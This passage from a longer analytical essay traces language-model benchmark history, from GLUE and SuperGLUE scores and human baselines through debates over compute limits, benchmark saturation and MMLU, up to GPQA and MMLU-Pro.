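| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 2,500 |
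| WNLI | Whether a sentence still holds when a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 |

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) includes sample items from MNLI and RTE. In the MNLI item, a speaker from St. Louis says the Cardinals were mostly a losing team there, so the correct label for the statement "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won" is contradiction. In the RTE item, the first text says some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians, and the second says Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants. The second doesn't follow from the first, but a system that only looked for shared words would probably say it did.

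The GLUE score is the plain average

GLUE = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

where each s is the score on one task, scaled to 100. For most tasks s is accuracy. For CoLA it is a correlation between the system's answers and the labels, which is 0 for uninformed guessing. When a task has two measures, s is their average. Every task has the same weight, so the 146 test items of WNLI count for as much as the 391,000 of QQP.

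### From 64 to 90 in eighteen months

The table combines scores from Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, with later results from the developers of RoBERTa and T5.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best baseline without pretraining beyond single words | 63.7 |
| 2018 | A system using ELMo | 66.5 |
| 2018 | GPT, OpenAI | 72.8 |
| Autumn 2018 | BERT, Google | 80.2 |
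| May 2019 | BigBird, a variant of BERT | 83.9 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet, Google and Carnegie Mellon | 88.4 |
| Late July 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook | 88.5 |
| October 2019 | T5, Google | 90.3 |
| – | Crowdworkers | 87.1 |

The best system in the original GLUE paper combined ELMo with training on all nine tasks at once and scored 70.0. Wang, Singh and colleagues concluded from this that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". That was true of the methods available in April 2018, but those methods were out of date within six months.

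Much of the later progress came from giving the same kind of network more training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and its task of predicting hidden words, but trained the model for longer and on ten times as much text. They concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained".

Weighting tasks equally made the rise in GLUE scores steeper. For about a year, no system beat the 65.1% it could get on WNLI by always giving the most common answer. In 2019 several teams found a way to generate extra training examples, and XLNet reached 90.4%. WNLI and RTE, where accuracy rose from 70.1% to 86.3%, accounted for 4.6 of the roughly eight points between BERT's and XLNet's average scores. For QNLI, some teams also began comparing candidate sentences with one another to find the most likely answer, instead of judging each on its own, which Liu and colleagues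 acknowledge makes the task much simpler. XLNet scored 98.6% on QNLI compared with BERT's 92.7%, which added another 0.7 points to the average.

### What the crowdworkers' 87.1 means

GLUE had no overall human baseline until Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured a score of 87.1 in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. They then had five workers label each of 500 test items per task (145 for WNLI) and scored the majority answer.

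Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate, and an earlier study supports them. Linguistics PhD students in that study scored 71.3 on CoLA, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers.

People did worse than BERT on the Quora questions, with an accuracy of 80.4% compared with 89.3%. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. The people tested had only 20 labelled examples from which to learn what the dataset counted as the same question, while BERT had 364,000.

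To find out how much unclear items had lowered the human score, Nangia and Bowman rescored people and BERT on only the items where all five workers agreed. People scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. BERT had looked closer to people than it was, partly because the test contained ambiguous items and labels that workers couldn't infer from the instructions. The larger gap probably overstates the difference, though, because requiring agreement also removes clear items that people find hard, and a fair comparison would include those.

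Nearly all of BERT's original gap with people came from RTE and WNLI, the tasks with the fewest training examples. On the other seven, people led by an average of only 0.6 points. Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on smaller samples. With at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5, and with 1,000 it did worse than people on the Quora questions. The critics of 2018 were therefore right that such models needed a lot of training data, even as the GLUE average approached the human baseline.

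GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of 1,100 items, which does not count towards the score. The researchers wrote the items to test particular features of language, such as double negation. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird". The measure, R₃, is a correlation like the one for CoLA, where 1 is perfect. Six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 items.

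The best system's score on the diagnostic set rose from 0.28 at launch to 0.42 in mid-2019, closing only about a quarter of the gap with humans. Over the same period, the top GLUE score passed the human baseline. On some features of the diagnostic set, systems did no better than chance. Because the set concentrates on difficult constructions, its scores are a poor guide to how often a system would fail on ordinary text, and Wang, Singh and colleagues advised against using it as a benchmark. The results do show that a system could beat people on GLUE while being much worse than them at handling logic and negation.

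### Eight tasks that BERT found hard

GLUE's creators had its replacement, SuperGLUE, ready before the top GLUE score passed the human baseline. A public call for tasks brought in about 30 proposals. Each task had to be beyond current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, with automatic scoring and public training data. After dropping proposals with unsuitable licences, complicated formats or little room for improvement, they tested BERT and people on the rest and removed tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training.

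In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) describe BERT's ability as the main obstacle to assembling SuperGLUE. They recall that the organisers had to drop most of the submitted tasks because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. The final benchmark had six new tasks and two from GLUE, RTE and a reworked version of WNLI called the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC).

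The new tasks include reading a passage and answering questions about it, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and choosing between two possible causes of an event. In one item from COPA, the causal task, the system has to decide whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" was caused by the sun rising or the grass being cut. In a WSC item, Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, and Pete puts them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful," and the system has to decide whether "he" is Pete.

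| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Always the most common answer | 47.1 |
| May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on related datasets | 71.5 |
| By October 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 |
| December 2020 | DeBERTa, Microsoft, single model | 89.9 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, ensemble | 90.3 |
| – | People | 89.8 |

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues expected the gaps between BERT and people on SuperGLUE to be "challenging to close". RoBERTa and then T5 closed 95% of the overall gap within about five months. The next 1.4 points took more than a year, and by then there was hardly any room for improvement left.

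They had also expected that closing the gap would take better learning techniques. Raffel and colleagues did make such improvements in T5, and a small T5 model beat an earlier design of about the same size that had trained on as much text. But they considered the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important factor in their best results.

*Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE in 2020, using 32 examples per task and no fine-tuning. This was slightly better than BERT had done after fine-tuning on the full training sets. The problem that Nangia and Bowman had found with small datasets was therefore becoming less severe, although GPT-3 needed far more pretraining text.

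The DeBERTa ensemble narrowly beat people on average, but it scored higher than them on only three of the eight tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that a higher average did not mean systems had surpassed people on every task. The lead also depended on MultiRC, a reading task on which DeBERTa was nine points ahead. Without it, people would have led 93.1 to 92.3. The human score on MultiRC came from only part of the test set, and Raffel and colleagues suspected that the task's scoring favoured machines. Some of the other test sets are very small. WSC has 146 test items, so six more correct answers would raise the SuperGLUE score by half a point, as much as DeBERTa's whole lead.

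### The same models on both benchmarks

BERT and RoBERTa are useful to compare because they share an architecture. On the public leaderboards, RoBERTa scored 8.3 points higher than BERT on GLUE and 15.6 points higher on SuperGLUE. The GLUE gap overstates RoBERTa's advantage because its developers combined five to seven models for each task and used the easier form of QNLI. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists single-model scores on GLUE's development sets, excluding WNLI. The next table uses those scores for GLUE and the official test scores for SuperGLUE.

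| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1 | 69.0 |
| RoBERTa | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| Gain in points | 4.8 | 15.6 |
| Relative error reduction | 30% | 50% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.90 |

The gain on SuperGLUE was more than three times as large in points and about twice as large in log-odds, so the compression of scores near 100 explains only part of the difference.

RTE belongs to both benchmarks, and RoBERTa's accuracy on it was about 16 points higher than BERT's in both sets of results. On the seven other GLUE tasks, the average gain was only 3.1 points, because BERT already scored 86 on them. On the six tasks new to SuperGLUE, it was 13.9 points. Part of that difference arose because the organisers had kept only tasks on which BERT did poorly. RoBERTa barely improved on the new task about word meanings, scoring 69.9% to BERT's 69.5%.

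The five sizes of T5 allow a cleaner comparison because one team trained them all the same way and the official servers scored them on both the GLUE and SuperGLUE test sets.

| Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 77.4 | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| 3 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 |

The largest model scored 12.9 points higher than the smallest on GLUE and 25.6 points higher on SuperGLUE. The gains in log-odds were 1.00 and 1.54, so the choice of unit explains only part of the difference. The last increase in size added 1.8 points on GLUE and 2.5 on SuperGLUE, which was also running out of room for improvement by then.

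Gains differed far more between individual tasks. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 97.5% on GLUE's film review task, and from 46.0%, slightly worse than chance, to 94.8% on COPA. Someone who looked only at the film reviews might have concluded that making a model 180 times larger hardly helped, much as Piekniewski had concluded from ImageNet scores that extra compute was no longer worthwhile.

### Saturation as a sign of progress

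GLUE's creators saw its flattening scores as a sign of rapid progress rather than a stall. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues called the progress "striking" and said they built SuperGLUE because GLUE's headroom was shrinking. Nangia and Bowman wrote of "dramatic progress" and asked whether standard benchmarks could still measure further improvement. When SuperGLUE also became saturated, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described the rapid pace as a sign that researchers might need a harder test.

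The speed of the rise probably made this reading easy. The GLUE record gained 18 points in the 15 months before it passed the human baseline, so when little room for improvement remained, few observers could have concluded that researchers had run out of ideas. ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, had approached their ceiling over several years of shrinking gains.

Bowman and Dahl worried about saturation because, they argued, developers of better systems could no longer demonstrate their improvements, and without a trusted benchmark, specialists could pick favourable tests and hide a lack of progress. They also noted that small gains near the top are hard to detect. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but they estimated that confirming it takes about a hundred times as many test items. The standard-error formula from the first section gives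 a factor of about 12, which would still mean expanding a test set from a few thousand items to tens of thousands.

### Shortcuts and underclaiming

Critics questioned whether the systems had learned the skills that the tasks were supposed to test. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues (2019) wrote sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Their test set, HANS, checks for three shortcuts, which *SesameBERT* (2019) lists as lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. A system that relies on lexical overlap accepts any second sentence made from words in the first, so it would decide that "The judge thanked the lawyer" implies "The lawyer thanked the judge". With the subsequence shortcut, a system accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, and with the constituent shortcut, it accepts any complete phrase or clause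 in it.

BERT did well on MNLI but poorly on HANS, which suggests that it used shortcuts such as the overlap rule. The benchmark could not reveal this because few MNLI examples contradict that rule. Wang, Singh and colleagues had seen hints of the same behaviour in GLUE's first baselines.

Bowman and Dahl considered this part of a wider failure. Systems at the top of the leaderboards could "fail dramatically on simple test cases" of the skills that the benchmarks covered. Ambiguous examples added to the problem. In one study of datasets like MNLI and RTE, about 20% of examples were significantly ambiguous. A model could therefore beat individual people by learning the annotators' usual choices, as on SQuAD.

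In the same year Bowman, who had helped create both benchmarks, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) that criticism had also gone too far. Bowman accepted that hype was a serious problem, but objected to papers that presented failures of old models as limits of current ones. Bowman examined a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from a 2021 language conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. A reader of such papers would compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of systems almost three years old.

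Bowman's main example was the experiment in which Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD paragraphs. Later papers cited it as evidence about deep learning in general, though the systems it tested predated BERT. The table gives F1 for the best system in that experiment and for two later models.

| Model | Year | Original paragraphs | One random distractor | Worst of several distractors |
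|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

Within two years, systems had halved their shortfall from a perfect score on the paragraphs with distractors, a slightly larger reduction than on the original paragraphs. They had therefore become less brittle as well as more accurate. But a random distractor still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with about three for the people in Jia and Liang's experiment.

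Another of Bowman's comparisons is weaker because the improvement reflects better training data as well as a better model. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's Winograd task, while DeBERTa scored 96%. But Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues had attributed BERT's low score to the small training set and the lack of generated examples. By July 2019, an ensemble based on BERT and trained with generated examples had scored 89% on GLUE's version of the task.

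Bowman also objected to how some later papers used a philosophical argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller had argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to things outside it. Bowman found this convincing under some definitions of meaning, but pointed out that it doesn't predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. The later papers had cited it as if it showed that high scores came from exploiting biased patterns.

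To prevent such misreadings, Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state which kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The last disclosure covers tests built from a model's errors, such as ImageNet-A.

The two positions are compatible, and Bowman held both. BERT's failure on HANS shows that a high MNLI score could come partly from shortcuts, but not that progress had stopped. The results with distracting sentences suggest that it continued. Still, the higher SuperGLUE scores don't prove that later models had stopped relying on shortcuts, since most of SuperGLUE's tasks draw training and test items from the same sources.

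## Predictions of a wall and reports of marginal gains, 2019 to 2023

While language systems were overtaking people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, some researchers predicted that AI would soon slow down because each advance needed far more computing power than the last. From 2021, others reported that scores on many established benchmarks were hardly rising. The predictions can be checked against later spending and results, but the reports are harder to interpret because small gains may mean only that the old tests left little room for improvement.

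### Pesenti's warning about cost

In December 2019 Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, told Wired that the field was about to "hit the wall". He said deep learning works best when researchers can scale it up, but the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year. An experiment might already cost seven figures, and he thought nobody could afford nine or ten, according to Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*.

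Pesenti was predicting a limit on spending and did not think that progress had stopped. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) reported that he had said in July that more computing power still brought gains, but that they would come more slowly because nobody could keep increasing computing power tenfold every year. In the Wired interview he also said that the field was "still progressing fast", as quoted in Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019). Headlines varied with the part of the interview that editors chose to emphasize. Mic announced a slowdown, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* called AI "rapidly advancing".

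If costs had grown tenfold a year from a seven-figure sum in 2019, they would have reached nine figures in 2021 and ten in 2022. Published estimates rose more slowly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) put the cost of training PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, at about $8 million. GPT-2 cost an estimated $50,000 in 2019, so even for language models, which started from a low base, the cost grew between five- and sixfold a year.

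Pesenti was therefore right that tenfold growth would not last, but he underestimated how much companies could afford to spend on training a model. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. By December 2022 Pesenti was excited by the progress of language models, according to Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*.

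### A price for fewer ImageNet errors

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to measure how much computation progress required. They collected 1,058 papers on five tasks, including image classification and question answering. For ImageNet they found enough detail on 62 networks to compare each one's error rate with the number of operations it performs on an image. The relationship they fitted is roughly

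error = a × C^(−1/9)

where C is the amount of computation and a is a constant. Dividing the error by k then takes k⁹ times as much computation, so halving it takes 2⁹, or about 500 times as much. The exponent could plausibly lie anywhere from 7 to 13.9, and computation explained 43% of the variation in performance.

In theory the exponent could be as low as 4. Dividing the error by k takes at least k² times as many training examples. Thompson and colleagues argued that the network has to grow in proportion to the data, and the computation needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it grows by a factor of at least k⁴. They thought the gap between 4 and 9 meant that researchers might still find much more efficient methods.

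The best network in their data misclassified 11.6% of the images. They estimated that reaching 5% would take at least 100,000 times more computation. The ninth power gives only about 2,000 times, but when they measured computation by the processors used and how long they ran, the exponent was about 14, which gives roughly 130,000 times. A formula in which computation grows exponentially instead fitted the data about equally well and gave a very different forecast.

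A year later, in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) estimated that if recent gains continued, a network with a 5% error rate would arrive by 2025 and cost $100 billion to train. They did not expect anyone to spend that much, and argued that researchers would have to find cheaper methods or accept much slower progress.

In an Alignment Forum discussion, the writer Gwern objected that *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) relied on scattered results from the literature instead of existing controlled experiments, in which researchers had enlarged a single design and measured the effect. Those results mix efficient designs with wasteful ones, so the fitted curve doesn't show what more computation would do for a good design. In the 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues replied that their approach better accounts for innovation across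 the field, which experiments on a single design leave out.

### Extrapolating past the ceiling

In the fitted formula, the error can fall all the way to zero if researchers buy enough computation. ImageNet's labels make that unrealistic. Vasudevan and colleagues' review of the remaining mistakes suggests that better recognition alone could bring accuracy to about 92.3%, which leaves an error of 7.7%. A more realistic formula is

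error = b + a × C^(−1/n)

where b is the error that better recognition cannot remove and n is the exponent for the rest. If b is about 7.7%, no amount of computation brings the error down to 5%, unless the network also learns more of the labellers' habits. The $100 billion is then the price of something that better recognition could not deliver.

Leaving out b also makes real improvements appear to require more computation than they do. As networks approach the ceiling, the recorded error falls less and less even if they keep removing a steady share of their genuine mistakes. In a formula without b, this slowdown looks like a rise in the computation needed for progress. In the 2022 revision, which included newer networks, the exponent rose from 9 to 12.5, so halving the error would take more than 5,000 times the computation. An approaching ceiling would produce such a rise, although the revision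 also used more data and counted operations differently.

The effect was large for the two leading networks that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed. Greedy Soups made 13% fewer errors than ViT-3B when judged by ImageNet's labels, but 34% fewer genuine errors. With an exponent of 12.5, a 13% reduction in errors should take about six times the computation. If that much computation removes 34% of the genuine errors, the exponent for those errors is only about 4.3, close to the theoretical minimum. One pair of networks is far too little evidence to establish that number, and the distortion is smaller for older networks, which were further from the ceiling.

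No classifier had reached a 5% error by 2025. The lowest error in the 2022 revision was CoCa's 9.0%. Progress on ImageNet did nearly stop, but the labels explain this at least as well as the cost of computing does. Gabriel Manso, a co-author of the paper, was still presenting the trend in 2024, when he said it would lead to an error of 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029 if it continued (Gill, 2024, *CCC @ AAAS*).

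Object detection is a better test of the forecast because scores had more room to improve. Thompson and colleagues found in 2020 that computation for this task rose with roughly the 50th power of performance. The best score they listed on COCO, a widely used detection benchmark, was 53.3 out of 100 in the first version of the paper and 63.3 in the 2022 revision. With an exponent of 50, that gain should have taken about 170,000 times the computation if performance is measured by the remaining error, or about 5,000 times if measured by the score. Even at tenfold growth a year, computation would have risen only a hundredfold in two years. Better designs and training must have produced much of the gain, as Thompson and colleagues had said would be necessary.

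### Flattening scores in the AI Index

The *2021 AI Index Report*, part of Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, said that performance was "starting to flatten" on some of the largest computer vision benchmarks and that the field needed harder ones. It also said that language systems were improving so quickly that they were outpacing the tests, and gave SuperGLUE as an example.

The editors described progress in vision as flattening and progress in language as advancing quickly, although the records on ImageNet and SuperGLUE were both about 90%. The difference was mostly in how quickly systems had reached that score. Ott and colleagues drew the same contrast in 2022.

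The 2023 edition, published on 3 April, covered the previous year. Its researchers examined more than 50 benchmarks in vision, language, speech and other areas. Vanessa Parli said they had seen "minimal progress" on most of them, and gave ImageNet's 0.1-point gain as an example. The report included only a little over 20 of the benchmarks, and the researchers left some of the others out because so little had changed. The published charts may therefore have shown more progress than the researchers saw overall.

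Stanford HAI quotes Parli explaining that most benchmarks were reaching 80 to 90% accuracy, where "we cannot do much better". This was nearly true for ImageNet, but a score in that range doesn't show that a benchmark has reached its ceiling, since systems had already passed an F1 of 95 on SQuAD 1.1.

Wladawsky-Berger (2023), in a summary of the report, contrasts a median improvement of 42.4% since the benchmarks' launch with a smaller one in the latest year. The first figure covers several years for most benchmarks, so it would be larger even if progress had been steady. Showing a slowdown would require comparing the latest year with a typical earlier year, preferably using a measure on which gains don't automatically shrink as scores approach the maximum.

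### What the report concluded and what readers took from it

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2023), the summary of the 2023 AI Index's technical chapter, said that AI kept setting records but that yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal". It then said that benchmarks were reaching saturation faster than before. If AI had been slowing down, new tests of similar difficulty should have lasted longer. The summary also mentioned new and more comprehensive sets of tests, and Stanford HAI's announcement of the index, *2023 AI Index* (2023), questioned whether ImageNet and SQuAD were still adequate measures of progress.

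Parli also concluded that the field needed new tests that cover more of what people want from AI, including how it trades accuracy against bias or toxicity. Her example was HELM, a Stanford project that tests models on many tasks and measures fairness, toxicity, efficiency and robustness as well as accuracy.

Some readers took the scores as a measure of AI progress itself. In *Stanford's 2023 AI Index Part 1*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin contrasted the "hoopla" around ChatGPT with Stanford's "more sober assessment" of AI progress in 2022, and quoted the sentence about marginal improvement as support. Wladawsky-Berger kept closer to the report and presented the same finding under the heading that traditional benchmarks were saturating.

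### What the old tests could not register

Between 2020 and early 2023, language models gained abilities that the older benchmarks measured badly or not at all. The first was learning from examples in the prompt. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. A user could type a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model would often solve it. Its parameters did not change, so the same model could switch from translation to arithmetic without fine-tuning.

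SuperGLUE's leaderboard ranked models by score, regardless of how many training examples they had used for each task. GPT-3 scored 17 points lower than T5, which had used the full training sets the year before, so someone who followed only the best score would have seen no progress. OpenAI's own tests showed large gains with scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered every two-digit addition problem correctly, while a version with 13 billion answered only about half correctly.

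OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series on human demonstrations and ratings to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Most established benchmarks scored labels or short answers and could not measure how well a system did these things. ChatGPT's popularity is weak evidence of a technical advance, though, because much of it came from giving the public a free and simple way to use a language model.

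Parli made the opposite criticism of the tests, using ChatGPT as her example. She said it did quite well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers, produced text its users didn't want and was difficult to interact with, all of which is compatible with rapid progress.

GPT-4 is the strongest evidence against a stall. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, less than three weeks before the AI Index came out, and published its results on exams written for people. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in about the bottom 10%. On the Advanced Placement Calculus BC exam, which is taken by American high school students and graded from 1 to 5, GPT-4 earned a 4 and GPT-3.5 a 1.

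The bar exam percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4 was probably too high. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later noted that OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it. He estimated that GPT-4 would have placed at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers. The improvement over GPT-3.5 was still very large, but it was uneven, since both models got a 2 in AP English Literature.

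OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same year in which Parli's team found minimal progress on most benchmarks. GPT-4 was far better at these exams than its predecessor, but the team could not have included an unreleased model, and a survey of published scores will always miss some of the latest work. Even if OpenAI had released GPT-4 at once, though, ImageNet could not have measured its improvement at calculus.

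*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) charts scores from 2020 to 2025 and reports that the best score rose on every major benchmark it covers. The best score to date cannot fall, so the absence of declines means little. The timing is more informative, because benchmarks passed 90% at different times and scores on newer tests kept rising after those on older tests had flattened.

### Marcus's essay of March 2022

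Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall. He returned to the idea in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), a year before GPT-4. This time he mainly disputed the belief that bigger models and more data would be enough to produce general intelligence.

That belief drew support from scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language models get better at predicting text, by a regular amount, as their size, data and computation grow. Marcus objected that predicting the next word well is different from understanding, so the scaling laws might be tracking the wrong measure. He also argued that a scaling law is only an observed trend, which could end as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.

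He also had evidence that larger models were not improving in every respect. Research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models bigger than GPT-3 had found that scale helped less with toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper had found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. This is a stronger argument than flat ImageNet scores, because the models were still far from perfect on these measures.

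Other examples involved unusual situations and failed forecasts. Given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. A Tesla failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the road. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest in a dungeon game whose layout changes every time, a system built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. Hinton had predicted in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but Marcus wrote that it had not replaced a single radiologist.

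Marcus proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols and explicit rules. He counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it combines neural networks with a search through possible moves. If such systems count as hybrids, some of the best-known successes of deep learning are also evidence for his approach.

Marcus later wrote that Altman had ridiculed him for doubting that scaling would lead to general intelligence. A reader objected under the same post that GPT-4 came out about a year after the essay and was a significant advance over GPT-3. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, a claim that GPT-4 does not refute.

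But Marcus also wrote in the essay that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits, "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He hedged this claim in the text but not in the title, and GPT-4 is strong evidence against it. He had listed reasoning among the abilities that were faltering, and a year later GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on law and calculus exams. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training computation, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from scale.

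Marcus's point about truthfulness held up better. OpenAI found that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before it was trained on human feedback, and much better afterwards. Scaling up pretraining had done little for this weakness, as Marcus had argued, but training on human feedback, also a deep learning method, reduced it without the symbolic rules he recommended.

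GPT-4 still made up facts, and OpenAI warned users about this when it released the model. Two years after the essay, Marcus wrote in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise the same concerns again, because progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them.

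## MMLU and the plateau claims of 2024 and 2025, seen from 2026

By 2024, MMLU, the exam-style benchmark that language model developers had quoted most often since 2020, no longer separated the best systems, which scored between about 86% and 89%. That April, Gary Marcus took the convergence of rival models as a sign of diminishing returns. In November 2024 news reports described disappointing pretraining runs at the leading companies, and in August 2025 GPT-5 struck many users as a small step. Each of these claims can be checked against harder tests and, since November 2026, against OpenAI's own record of its pretraining.

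### An exam in 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU because systems had reached human level on GLUE and SuperGLUE but still understood language much less well than people. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. Another asks whether a salesman who ignored a no-trespassing sign can recover damages after a buried explosive injured him.

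In MMLU, a model is given up to five solved examples and then a question with four options. Its answer is the letter it assigns the highest probability. The model isn't fine-tuned on a training set, so the score mostly reflects what it learned in pretraining.

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and crowdworkers scored 34.5%. The expert baseline of 89.8% is an estimate. For exams with published results, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score, which is around 87% for the medical questions, and they made an educated guess for the rest. No group of experts sat the test, so a model that scores 90% has only exceeded this estimate.

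The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU. Smaller versions, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. MMLU was too hard to show any difference between these three, although the largest was almost five times the size of the smallest. Accuracy on SuperGLUE rose more steadily with size.

### From 44% to about 90%

| Date | Model | MMLU score |
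|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 43.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla, DeepMind | 67.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | 86.4% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic | 86.8% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, OpenAI | 88.7% |
| April 2025 | o3, OpenAI | 93% |

MMLU scores at first rose faster than forecasters had expected. In 2021 they predicted that the record would be 63.4% in June 2023. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) points out that Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early, although it was much smaller than Gopher. GPT-4 then beat the forecast by 23 points. In the year after GPT-4, the scores in the table rose by less than half a point.

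Errors in the test explain part of that. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Aryo Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck a sample of questions and estimated that 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong reference answer, two correct options or an unclear question. In virology the figure was 57%. A model that answered every sound question correctly would score about 93.5% if it got all the faulty ones wrong, and about 95% if it guessed on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 93%, which is close to that ceiling.

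Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% on MMLU's mathematics to 31% on a set of five subjects. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty, so these are probably not shares of all the questions.

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 scored about seven points below the lower estimate of MMLU's ceiling, so errors in the answer key alone can't explain why their scores were almost the same. Either the two models were about equally capable, or MMLU was a poor test of the ways they differed.

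### Converging scores in April 2024

Marcus argued on his Substack in April 2024 that a year of heavy investment had produced several models at roughly GPT-4's level and none far above it. If progress were exponential, he reasoned, somebody should have pulled well ahead. He also disputed a popular claim that the capabilities of language models doubled every 5 to 14 months, because the study behind it had instead measured how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance was falling.

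Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were 0.4 points apart on MMLU but almost 15 points apart on GPQA, a harder test. People with or working towards doctorates wrote GPQA's questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a search engine would not help much. Experts in the relevant field scored about 65%, and skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with web access. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it reported a score of 50.4% on GPQA's hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, and 35.7% for GPT-4.

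MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU with ten options per question and questions that require more reasoning, also separated models better. Yubo Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo by about nine points on MMLU-Pro, compared with about two on MMLU.

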